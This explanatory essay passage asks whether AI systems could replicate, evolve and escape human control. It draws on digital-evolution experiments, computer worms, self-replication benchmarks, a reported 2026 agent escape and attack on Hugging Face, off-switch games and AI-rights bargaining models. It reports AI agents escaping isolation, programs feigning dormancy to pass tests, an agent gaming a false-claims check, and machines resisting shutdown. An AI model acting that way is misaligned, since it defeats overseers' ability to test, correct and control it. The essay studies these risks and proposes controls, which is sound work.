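The argument also requires that programs survive because of something their copies inherit. If a clean-up misses a program only because its computer was off that day, its copies will be no harder to delete next time. Even an inherited advantage may be small. Suppose each clean-up misses 1 per cent of ordinary copies and 2 per cent of a variant. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies doubles each time, so a variant that starts at one in a million needs about 20 clean-ups to make up half the population. The resistant pests in the earlier example had a 90-fold advantage and needed just over three treatments.

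Most of the doubt concerns the opening claim, that AI systems will copy themselves with inherited differences. *Some Thoughts on AI* points out that self-improvement is not replication. A program that rewrites its own code and discards the old version may become more capable, but there is still only one program, so selection cannot occur.

### Parasites in Tierra

Programs can evolve in environments that people build for them. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) traces the study of evolving programs to the computer viruses of the 1980s. Steen Rasmussen added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's resources, but many of the mutants were too unstable for scientific experiments.

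A year later, the ecologist Thomas Ray solved much of this problem in Tierra by giving each program a block of memory that others could not overwrite. Selection favoured only fast copying. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and shorter programs soon displaced it because they took less time to copy. Some then lost their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. One of these parasites had only 45 instructions.

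Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, as did hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* adds that the programs later began to exchange code and cooperate. Ray had designed none of these relationships. Tierra is therefore good evidence that resistance can evolve in software, although the parasites were adapting to other programs and nobody was trying to remove them.

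Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, lets researchers study resistance more closely. Its programs earn extra processor time by performing small calculations. In one set-up, a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same calculations. A host can therefore become resistant by stopping the calculations it shares with the parasite, but it may lose the processor time they earned. Fortuna and colleagues also note that parasitic relationships can evolve into mutualism under some conditions.

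### An attempt to hold back evolution in Avida

Ofria once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' anecdotes, describes the result.

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead during the test and copied quickly afterwards.

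Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because programs now only sometimes performed the calculations that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test.

Repeating the test would have helped only up to a point. If a program shows the forbidden behaviour with probability s in each test, its chance of passing k independent tests is

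(1 − s)ᵏ

A program that shows the behaviour in half of its tests (s = 0.5) has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten tests. One that shows it in a tenth of them (s = 0.1) has a 35 per cent chance. More testing would therefore have favoured programs that showed the behaviour rarely, though those programs would also have gained less from it. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

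This is the closest match to the argument about AI, because a person imposed a control and the population evolved around it twice, even though the programs did not understand the test. But Ofria eventually succeeded, and he could pause the whole simulated world, observe every birth and delete any program. Nobody has those powers over the internet.

The same collection includes other cases in which researchers eventually closed the loophole. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, once produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, so that it and all its competitors received perfect scores. The researchers could fix such problems by changing the test or forbidding certain behaviour. These anecdotes can't show how often evolution defeats a control, since Lehman and colleagues collected them for being surprising.

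### Computer worms

Self-copying programs have also spread outside the laboratory. In 1971, Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, and another program, Reaper, removed it.

Later worms did much more damage. In January 2003, Slammer infected about 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. Its copies used so much network capacity that they slowed one another down, and some cash machines stopped working. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files and directly disrupted health care, a basic need. The health service in England estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments.

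Conficker appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers. Its creators released several versions as defenders responded, and security companies were still finding it on hundreds of thousands of machines years later.

A simple model shows how a worm can persist without taking over every computer. Let x be the infected share of vulnerable computers, b the number of others that each infected computer would infect per day if all of them were clean, and c the share of infected computers that their owners clean each day. Then

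dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − cx

If the worm's infection rate b is greater than the cleaning rate c, the infected share of machines settles at 1 − c/b. With b = 0.11 and c = 0.10, that is about 9 per cent. If owners raise c to 0.12, the worm dies out. The model treats all owners alike, but a real worm can survive for years on machines that nobody cleans.

Boudry regards malware as the closest existing analogue to feral AI. He points out that defenders have fought malware for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he expects a similar arms race with feral AI. This history supports him on programs that copy themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that evolve, because worms mostly rely on the people who write them for improvements. Boudry mentions viruses that alter their own code, but disguising each copy differently does not necessarily make later copies better at spreading.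 Conficker improved because people rewrote it, so its development was more like the breeding of fighting dogs than the evolution of resistance in bacteria.

### What current AI systems have done

Escape, copying and evolution are easy to confuse in reports about AI "self-replication". A system escapes if it acts outside the limits people set for it, and it copies itself if it starts another working copy. It evolves only if the copies inherit differences and selection acts on those differences over generations.

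Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. Each system combined a language model with software that let it act on a computer. Some of the successful models had 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues rely on this result in their reply to Boudry. They also cite a 2026 study, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

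The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills of self-replication separately. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, covered obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new computers and keeping the copies running. On 15 of 20 types of task, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The same was true of the hardest versions of 9 of the 20 types. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

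Success within ten attempts is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, a system needs a success rate of only 6.7 per cent per attempt to have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A system with that rate on each of four necessary steps would complete all four on the first try about once in 50,000 times. It could do far better if it could retry each step. Models have also improved since then. AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

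The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of agents it believed it had isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

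This was a serious escape, but it isn't evidence that the agents evolved, because they were already running when they found one another. Their exchange of files resembles the gene transfer that spreads resistance between bacteria, since a method that one agent discovers can reach hundreds of others without any of them reproducing. A developer could also unknowingly breed a tendency to escape by rewarding training runs that scored well because the agents had broken out. Later models might then inherit that tendency.

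| Case | Escape? | Self-copying? | Inherited differences under selection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra's parasites | No | Yes, with a neighbour's code | Yes |
| Ofria's programs in Avida | Evaded a test, but stayed in Avida | Yes | Yes |
| Computer worms | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since authors supply most changes |
| Pan and colleagues' tests, 2025 | In some trials | Yes | No |
| Hacking and self-replication study, 2026 | Yes, onto other computers | Yes | Not shown |
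| AISI's tests, 2025 | Component skills only | Component skills only | No |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

No case in the table combines all three outside a closed digital world. But the evidence for escape and copying is now strong enough that it would be unwise to rely on current systems being unable to do either. It is still uncertain whether escaped copies could support themselves long enough to evolve.

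### Directed variation

If AI systems began to evolve, they might adapt much faster than bacteria because they could redesign themselves and pass on what they had learned. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolve by passing on traits they acquire during their lives.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much difference this makes in a model. As in their earlier work with Brennan, the best mix of actions matches how often the environment rewards each one. The environment used to reward one action 40 per cent of the time and now rewards it 60 per cent of the time, and only one member of the population in 10,000 already uses the new best mix. They calculate how many generations the population takes to eliminate 99 per cent of the loss in growth caused by its outdated behaviour.

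| Mechanism | What changes between generations | Generations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | The well-adapted members become more common | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also close a tenth of the remaining gap and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | They also generate and test a new variant before learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | They choose the best of ten new variants before learning | 3.9 |

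The Darwinian process is slow because the well-adapted members grow only about 8 per cent faster than the rest. At that rate, they need about 114 generations to reach half the population. In the Lamarckian process, the lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so closing a tenth of the gap each generation multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. After 22 generations, about 1 per cent of the loss is left.

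These numbers depend on the chosen parameters, and a generation isn't a fixed length of time. Lo and Zhao note that each generation takes longer if a system has to test its variants one after another. The numbers also depend on the assumption that the system learns effectively, which might be difficult when it is trying to evade an unfamiliar defence.

Directed variation could nevertheless undermine the reassurance from smallpox. Suppose 100 AI copies escape and each copy starts four more, but people delete 80 per cent of the new ones before they can copy themselves. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors on average, and the line dies out after about 500 copies in total. An alteration that halved the deletion rate would let each copy leave 2.4 successors. If this alteration arises by accident in one copy in ten million, it has a 0.005 per cent chance of appearing among those 500 copies, but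 if one copy in 100 can work it out, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

The direction of improvement matters as much as its speed. Lo and Zhao also consider a system that improves towards the wrong target because its test is flawed. Generating more variants then produces the wrong behaviour sooner, even as test scores rise. They cite a descendant agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a check for false claims of having used tools, without fixing the underlying problem.

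In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population because reproduction depends on real results and not on the test, but this can be slow. If the flawed test favours an even split between the two actions when 60 per cent is best, the well-adapted members grow only 2 per cent faster than the others. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 450 generations to reach half the population. If the correction happened outside human control, it might not be good for people, since it would favour whatever spreads best.

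### Hardware and defenders

AI copies need expensive equipment, whereas bacteria need only food and somewhere to grow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, so running it takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, one copy costs $1,200 a day, and 1,000 copies cost $1.2 million a day. An escaped system would have to earn the rent or steal the computing without anyone noticing.

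This gives people real protection against the largest models, but less against small ones. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at the same precision, and less when compressed. Prompts and memories are smaller still. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A lineage of prompts, skills and memories would still need a model to run on, much as Tierra's parasites needed their neighbours' copying code. If a company operated that model, the company could cut off the lineage's access to it.

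Defenders can use AI too. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones, and defenders have the advantage that one update can repair millions of computers. The history of worms suggests that people often delay these repairs. Six months before the Slammer attack, Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw the worm exploited. It had also released one for WannaCry's flaw two months before that attack, but in both cases many owners had not installed the update.

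OpenAI took seven days after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. If an evolving system produced a new generation every hour, that delay would have allowed 168 generations. AI systems used for defense could shorten the delay, but they might share weaknesses with the systems they target, particularly if both descend from the same model.

### Whether parasites spare their hosts

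Boudry also argues that evolution seldom produces a permanent victory, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

A parasite that depends on one host has fewer chances to spread as that host becomes rare, so it often declines before the last host dies. This protects the host less when the parasite can live elsewhere.

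The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, including 90 presumed extinct. Other researchers have questioned how well the data support these totals, but few doubt that the fungus has caused extinctions. It can persist in species that tolerate it, such as the American bullfrog, and keep infecting vulnerable species until none are left. Trade in live amphibians helped spread it to populations that had never been exposed to it.

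Roughly 8,000 amphibian species are known, so even 90 extinctions amount to only about 1 per cent of them. Boudry's "rarely" is therefore right as a count of species, but it is less reassuring about whether any particular species will be one of the exceptions.

Chestnut blight, another fungus, reached the United States around 1900 and killed some three to four billion American chestnut trees within about fifty years. Surviving roots still send up shoots, but the blight usually kills them before they mature. The fungus also lives on oaks, so it survived the near disappearance of chestnuts. People and wildlife in the Appalachian Mountains lost an important source of food even though the species did not go extinct.

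European chestnuts fared better than American ones, partly because a virus spread through the fungus in Europe and weakened it. The virus resembles the hyper-parasites in Tierra, and its effect lends some support to Boudry's hope that one kind of AI could restrain another. But the virus spread far less well among the American strains of the fungus, so a similar restraint on AI may come too late or not at all.

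Chestnut blight took decades to do its damage, which counts against Boudry's claim that only a very fast takeover could be disastrous. The outcome depends on how quickly each side adapts relative to the other, and chestnuts take years to produce seed, while the fungus can reproduce many times in a season. People can change their defences without waiting for a new generation, so they are much better placed to adapt than trees, but laws and industrial equipment still take years to change.

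The comparison with parasites may also be wrong to treat people as the host, since a feral AI would live on computers. If it depended only on computers, the usual pattern would give it reason to spare them rather than people. For now, people run the power stations and chip factories that computers require, so a system that destroyed human society would probably destroy its own supply of power and chips. This protection for people would weaken as machines took over that work.

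Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which is one large exception to his rule. He replies that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. His case therefore depends more on whether domesticated AI stays capable and under control than on how parasites usually behave.

### Controls on copying

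The abstract of *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, the April paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, proposes controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection to disfavour deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the most important condition is centralised human control over reproduction, which has to be "absolute and complete".

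Nobody can meet that standard for models whose weights are already public, because recalling every copy is impossible. A central controller would also have great power over other people's use of AI, and its mistakes could affect every system at once. But the earlier arithmetic suggests that partial control can still be useful. The table extends the example, still assuming that one copy in 100 works out how to avoid deletion.

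| Copies that escape | Average successors per copy | Total copies before the line dies out | Chance that a resistant variant appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.8 | 500 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 125 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 6% |

In this example, preventing most escapes helps more than deleting escaped copies faster, and doing both helps most. Governments could start with rules for large data centres, because the most capable models need so many chips that few places can run them. Such rules would do little about small models on private computers.

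The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help people respond when a control fails. If one variant turned out to be dangerous, its developer could use the records to find its descendants and withdraw them. Rana and Singh also propose signed variants that developers can revoke, which would make withdrawal easier, provided the computers running the variants checked the signatures.

Ofria's final fix in Avida, which relied on lineage tracking, worked because he could see every line of descent, measure what the programs did and remove offenders immediately. A company's records, however, would contain only the ancestry it knew about, so they would miss copies made by thieves. The company would also have to monitor systems in use to detect changes in their behaviour.

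Rana and Singh's five-part assessment of what a system would need to evolve improves on asking only how capable a model is. A worm can copy itself and reach other computers but usually lacks a way to produce useful variation. The Hugging Face agents reached the outside world and shared files, yet it isn't clear that anything they learned would have persisted in later systems. The two cases call for different precautions, and a single capability score might not show that.

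The assessment is less precise about how much of each property is too much. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their examples are mostly prohibitions, such as the ban on acquiring cloud computers. Regulators would also need quantities, perhaps the average number of successors a system starts without approval and how similar those successors' behaviour is to its own. If the average is zero, evolution outside human control can't begin, however capable the system is.

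Rana and Singh also want shutdown tests under conditions that differ from training. This would avoid Ofria's mistake of testing every program with the same inputs. His second attempt suggests that varying the inputs may still not be enough to catch a system that resists shutdown only occasionally, so developers would have to keep checking systems after release.

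## What could make machines keep cooperating with people

Controls on copying would limit how many AI systems people have to live with, but wouldn't give those systems a reason to keep supplying food, power or care. A machine might do so because its builders gave it that purpose, because people offer it something in exchange, or because it would break down without them. People look after others for the same reasons. A parent feeds a child out of love, a baker feeds strangers for money, and a beekeeper feeds bees through the winter because the orchard needs them in spring. The parent carries on even without needing anything from the child, but the baker stops serving customers who can't pay, and the beekeeper may let the hives die after selling the orchard.

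### Purpose: machines that are unsure what people want

In the usual design, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it, including any mistake they made in writing it down. Russell's coffee robot disables the person at the switch because it is certain that fetching coffee is all that matters. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles for a different design:

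1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from what people do.

A robot built this way treats a person reaching for its off switch as evidence of what that person wants. The person probably has a reason, so letting them switch it off may satisfy their preferences better than bringing the coffee.

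Russell and three colleagues put this idea into a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. The robot doesn't know U, the value of the action to the person. Acting at once is worth the average of U over the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth zero. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting at once or switching off.

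Suppose a farm robot could drain a marsh to grow wheat. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the villagers would value the result at +10, and a 40 per cent chance that they would value it at −10 because they fish there. Draining the marsh at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by letting the villagers stop it.

This result depends on the villagers' judgement. If they make the right decision with probability q, asking is worth

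0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that they wanted wheat, they would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to allow shutdown if it is too certain what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

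This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a machine that learns should become more certain over time, while people go on making mistakes. A defender could reply that a machine that really knows what people want doesn't need an off switch, but a machine can also become certain of something false. In 2017, Ryan Carey showed that programmers' errors in describing the possible preferences can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the farm robot's programmers left out the possibility that a marsh is a burial ground, the robot could watch the villagers for years and become confident about what they want without ever considering that possibility.

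People also disagree. If some villagers want wheat and others want fish, the machine needs a rule for weighing their claims. Changing people's preferences might also be easier for the machine than satisfying them; it could, for example, persuade them to accept less food. Russell discusses both problems in the book, but neither has an agreed solution. A machine could also defer perfectly to the company that owns it while the company neglects everyone else.

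Still, purpose is the only one of the three grounds that does not depend on the machine needing anything from people. If engineers could build in the right purpose and make it last, the machine would keep providing for people even after it no longer needed them. Developers now train language models partly on human ratings, which teaches the models what people approve of, but nobody has shown that this produces the lasting uncertainty Russell has in mind.

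### Bargaining: the prisoner's dilemma

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask what law could do if AI systems end up with goals that differ from people's. They point out that an AI system is currently the property of the company that made it, which may retrain or delete it at will. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares only some of its goals, and a capable system that foresees this has good reason to resist. The company gets the benefit of switching the system off, but everyone who might help the company shares the risk of retaliation.

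Salib and Goldstein describe a game with illustrative payoffs, in which people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting AI down, retraining it and controlling it totally, while attacks by AI include anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
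| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

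Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not help, because an AI system that already expects people to delete it has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs were favourable. Out of a payoff of 5,000 from a successful attack, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AI, and keep more than 3,000 to make the arrangement worthwhile for themselves. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could meet both conditions. AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

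One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because whoever won a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, and both parties gain from each one. In the proposal's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

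Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights that people have. They think rights to reproduce, improve themselves and keep their activities private would make AI systems more dangerous, because the systems could use each right to change the balance of power quickly or to hide that it was changing.

### How much the future has to matter

The theory of repeated games gives a standard condition for when future cooperation outweighs a present gain. Suppose two parties face the same dilemma round after round, and each cooperates until the other attacks, then never cooperates again. Cooperation can last if

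δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The symbols mean the following:

- T, the temptation, is the payoff in one round from attacking a party that cooperates.
- R, the reward, is the payoff to each party in a round when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff to each party in a round when both attack.
- δ (delta), the discount factor, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if a party is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

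Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R / (1 − δ). Attacking is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP / (1 − δ). Requiring the first total to be at least as large as the second and rearranging gives the condition.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a decisive victory raises T to 20, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. If the future is discounted only because the relationship might end, cooperation survives a 50 per cent chance of the relationship ending after each round in the first case, but only about a 10 per cent chance in the second.

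If an AI discounts future payoffs enough, attacking people can be worth more to it than trading with them forever. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model, and they are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation wins. In their model, an attack yields 5,000 at once and ends the game, while trade yields 3 a round. If each round's payoff counts δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − δ). When δ is 0.999, that is 3,000, less than the attack yields. Trade can be worth more only if δ is above 0.9994.

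How extreme this requirement is depends on how long a round lasts. If the parties discount the future only because the relationship might end, a δ of 0.9994 means they expect about 1,667 more rounds. That is more than four and a half years at one trade a day, but less than two days at a thousand trades a day, provided each trade is still worth 3. Cooperation depends on how large the gains from trade are compared with what an attacker could seize, and nobody has measured either for AI.

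Even when trade is worth more to both sides, they may still attack each other, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side therefore has to believe that the other intends to trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while they are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could take all the value of a weak system's work, so sharing it would be a believable sign of their intentions because they would be giving up something they could have kept.

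### Unequal power and enforcement

The repeated-game condition assumes that the victim of an attack survives to retaliate. If a machine wins decisively, it doesn't face the punishment payoff P in later rounds. Instead, it collects some payoff V each round from the resources it has captured, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − V)

With T = 5 and R = 3, the threshold is 0.5 when V is 1 and about 0.67 when V is 2. When V is 3, the threshold is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. A machine that can earn as much from captured resources as from trade has no reason to keep trading, however patient it is. The title of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states a general objection of this kind.

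Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI system that could win a conflict with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from people. They think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because it would need to win before people could destroy the things it wanted. They add that human work might stay worth buying for a long time because of comparative advantage. They also suggest ways to keep an attacker's likely losses high. A global off switch would deter an AI system even if it worked only some of the time, and so might a device that crippled the production of advanced chips if people lost a war.

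However, deterring an attack does not guarantee people a livelihood. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40 per cent of the original resources from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. The table extends the example to stronger machines.

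| Machines' chance of winning | Machines' expected share from war | People's expected share from war | People's share under a peaceful deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 16% | 16% to 36% |
| 95% | 76% | 4% | 4% to 24% |

Peace is better than war for both sides in every row. But in the last row, people might have to accept as little as 4 per cent of the world's resources, which may not be enough to feed them all. Bargaining between unequal parties can therefore prevent a war and still leave people's basic needs unmet.

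Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence mostly concerns groups that could not easily destroy each other. Trade offers less protection when one side can take what it wants. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition as a warning, since it seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent even though this stifled the country's trade.

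The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney made a related argument in 1994 about white settlers and Native Americans. Settlers often acquired land by negotiation while fighting was expensive for them. They used force more often after the United States built up a standing army, which let them pass the cost of fighting on to taxpayers. Other causes also shaped this history, but it resembles the case of people and AI more than trade between equals does, because the balance of power changed while the two sides were bargaining.

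A shift in power can also lead the side that is losing power to attack early. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of Germany, which some historians think entered the First World War partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. People might attack AI systems for the same reason, and trade could make this more likely by making the systems richer. Salib and Goldstein would address this by attaching duties to AI systems' rights. The systems would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach had helped the system gain power, since the breach might not yet have harmed anyone.

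Courts can impose such penalties only while they are stronger than the party they judge. Engineers might instead build AI agents that cannot break certain promises. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that agents able to make binding promises could also make binding threats, and that a commitment may be believable only if no human can intervene. If a false alarm triggered such a threat, nobody could stop the agent from carrying it out.

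*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that AI systems should have an inalienable right to their own weights and the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that legal protection would also make AI systems less afraid of one another, and that the arrangement would hold even if they only pretended to be loyal to people. This right would be risky during a shortage. In the imagined town, the town could not lawfully cut off the data centre's electricity, even while homes went without.

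Hendrycks thinks giving AI rights is dangerous. He expects some systems to take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, which could lead governments to grant them a right not to be switched off. That would make it harder for people to take back control. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack. They may be right, but withdrawing the rights would help little if the attack had already succeeded.

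### How partnerships between species last

Many species cooperate without courts or contracts. Biologists have found several conditions that keep such partnerships going.

**By-product benefits** arise when each party helps the other by doing what is best for itself. Coyotes and badgers in Wyoming hunt ground squirrels together. Squirrels that run from a digging badger may meet the coyote, and a waiting coyote keeps others in their burrows, where the badger can reach them. Researchers found that coyotes hunting with a badger caught about a third more squirrels than coyotes hunting alone. Neither animal gives anything up, so neither can gain by cheating, but the partnership lasts only while their interests coincide.

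**Choice of partner.** Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, though they prefer to eat their clients' protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and his colleagues found that clients with several cleaners within reach tend to go elsewhere after bad service. Cleaners usually serve these clients before those that can reach only one cleaner and have to wait.

**Sanctions.** Soybeans house bacteria in their roots and feed them sugars, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some roots with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could supply the plant with very little. Those bacteria left about half as many descendants as the others, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply.

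**Shared reproduction.** Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera*, which make nutrients that plant sap lacks. A mother aphid passes the bacteria to her young, so bacteria that weaken their host also reduce their own chance of leaving descendants. The partnership has lasted more than 100 million years.

Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox showed in 2006 how a partnership can turn into parasitism when one partner's reproduction no longer depends on the other's. They studied a jellyfish that gets food from algae living in its tissues. In one group, the algae could pass only from a jellyfish to its own offspring. In the other, they could pass only to unrelated young jellyfish, so their spread no longer depended on their host's reproduction. The algae in the second group evolved to multiply and leave their hosts faster, and those hosts grew and reproduced less.

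Partnerships can also decay because one side no longer needs the other's service. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues compared clover's nitrogen-supplying bacteria from Michigan fields that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years with those from unfertilised fields. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised fields was 17 to 30 per cent smaller. Those bacteria had become worse partners, though not necessarily parasites. A likely reason is that clover with plenty of fertiliser had less to gain from rewarding good bacteria.

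### Which conditions hold between people and AI

AI systems and the companies that run them currently depend on people much more than people depend on AI for basic needs. People grew food and treated the sick before AI existed, and could do so again, though with some loss. The other conditions hold to different degrees.

| Condition | Does it hold today? | If machines no longer needed people |
| --- | --- | --- |
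| By-product benefits | Often, since companies earn money by running systems that customers find useful | It would hold only where machines' own activities happened to help people |
| Choice of partner | Yes, where people can switch to another system or do without | People could still choose, but losing their custom would not matter to the machine |
| Sanctions | Yes, for systems that people can retrain or cut off | They would work only if people could still cut off power or chips |
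| Shared reproduction | Mostly no | No |

Sanctions against AI systems may be weaker than they seem. A soybean can penalise unhelpful bacteria in one part of its roots without harming the rest, but cutting off an AI system that runs a power grid could leave a city without electricity. Hendrycks warns that AI systems might embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, which would make people reluctant to shut them down. People would then be less able to punish a system that stopped cooperating, even if it still needed them.

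Shared reproduction is the weakest of the four. A company makes more copies of a model when customers pay for it, whether or not earlier customers are thriving. AI here resembles the algae that could spread to unrelated jellyfish. Copying still depends somewhat on customers' welfare, because destitute customers stop paying, but a company can replace them with richer ones. That dependence would weaken further if machines began buying from one another.

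The mutual dependence that Butler relied on is real today. It gives people a practical way to stay safe for longer, by keeping control of a few things that machines need and can't easily make for themselves, such as chip factories. But companies have good commercial reasons to build robots that would end that dependence.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some writers take a more hopeful view of what happens between powerful parties with different goals. They argue that such parties seldom destroy each other and usually settle into one of three relationships:

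- Mutualism, as between people and honeybees. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them.
- Avoidance, as between people and jellyfish. Swimming somewhere else is cheaper than killing every jellyfish.
- Indifference, as between people and most plankton. People hardly ever think about them.

Greater intelligence makes it easier to destroy others, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them. A very capable AI system that wanted more energy might find a new source instead of fighting over power stations. On this view, capability alone is no reason to expect disaster more often than it happens in nature. The AI researcher Katja Grace adds that people fail to trade with ants largely because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work in places people can't reach if people could ask them to, whereas people and AI systems can already talk to each other.

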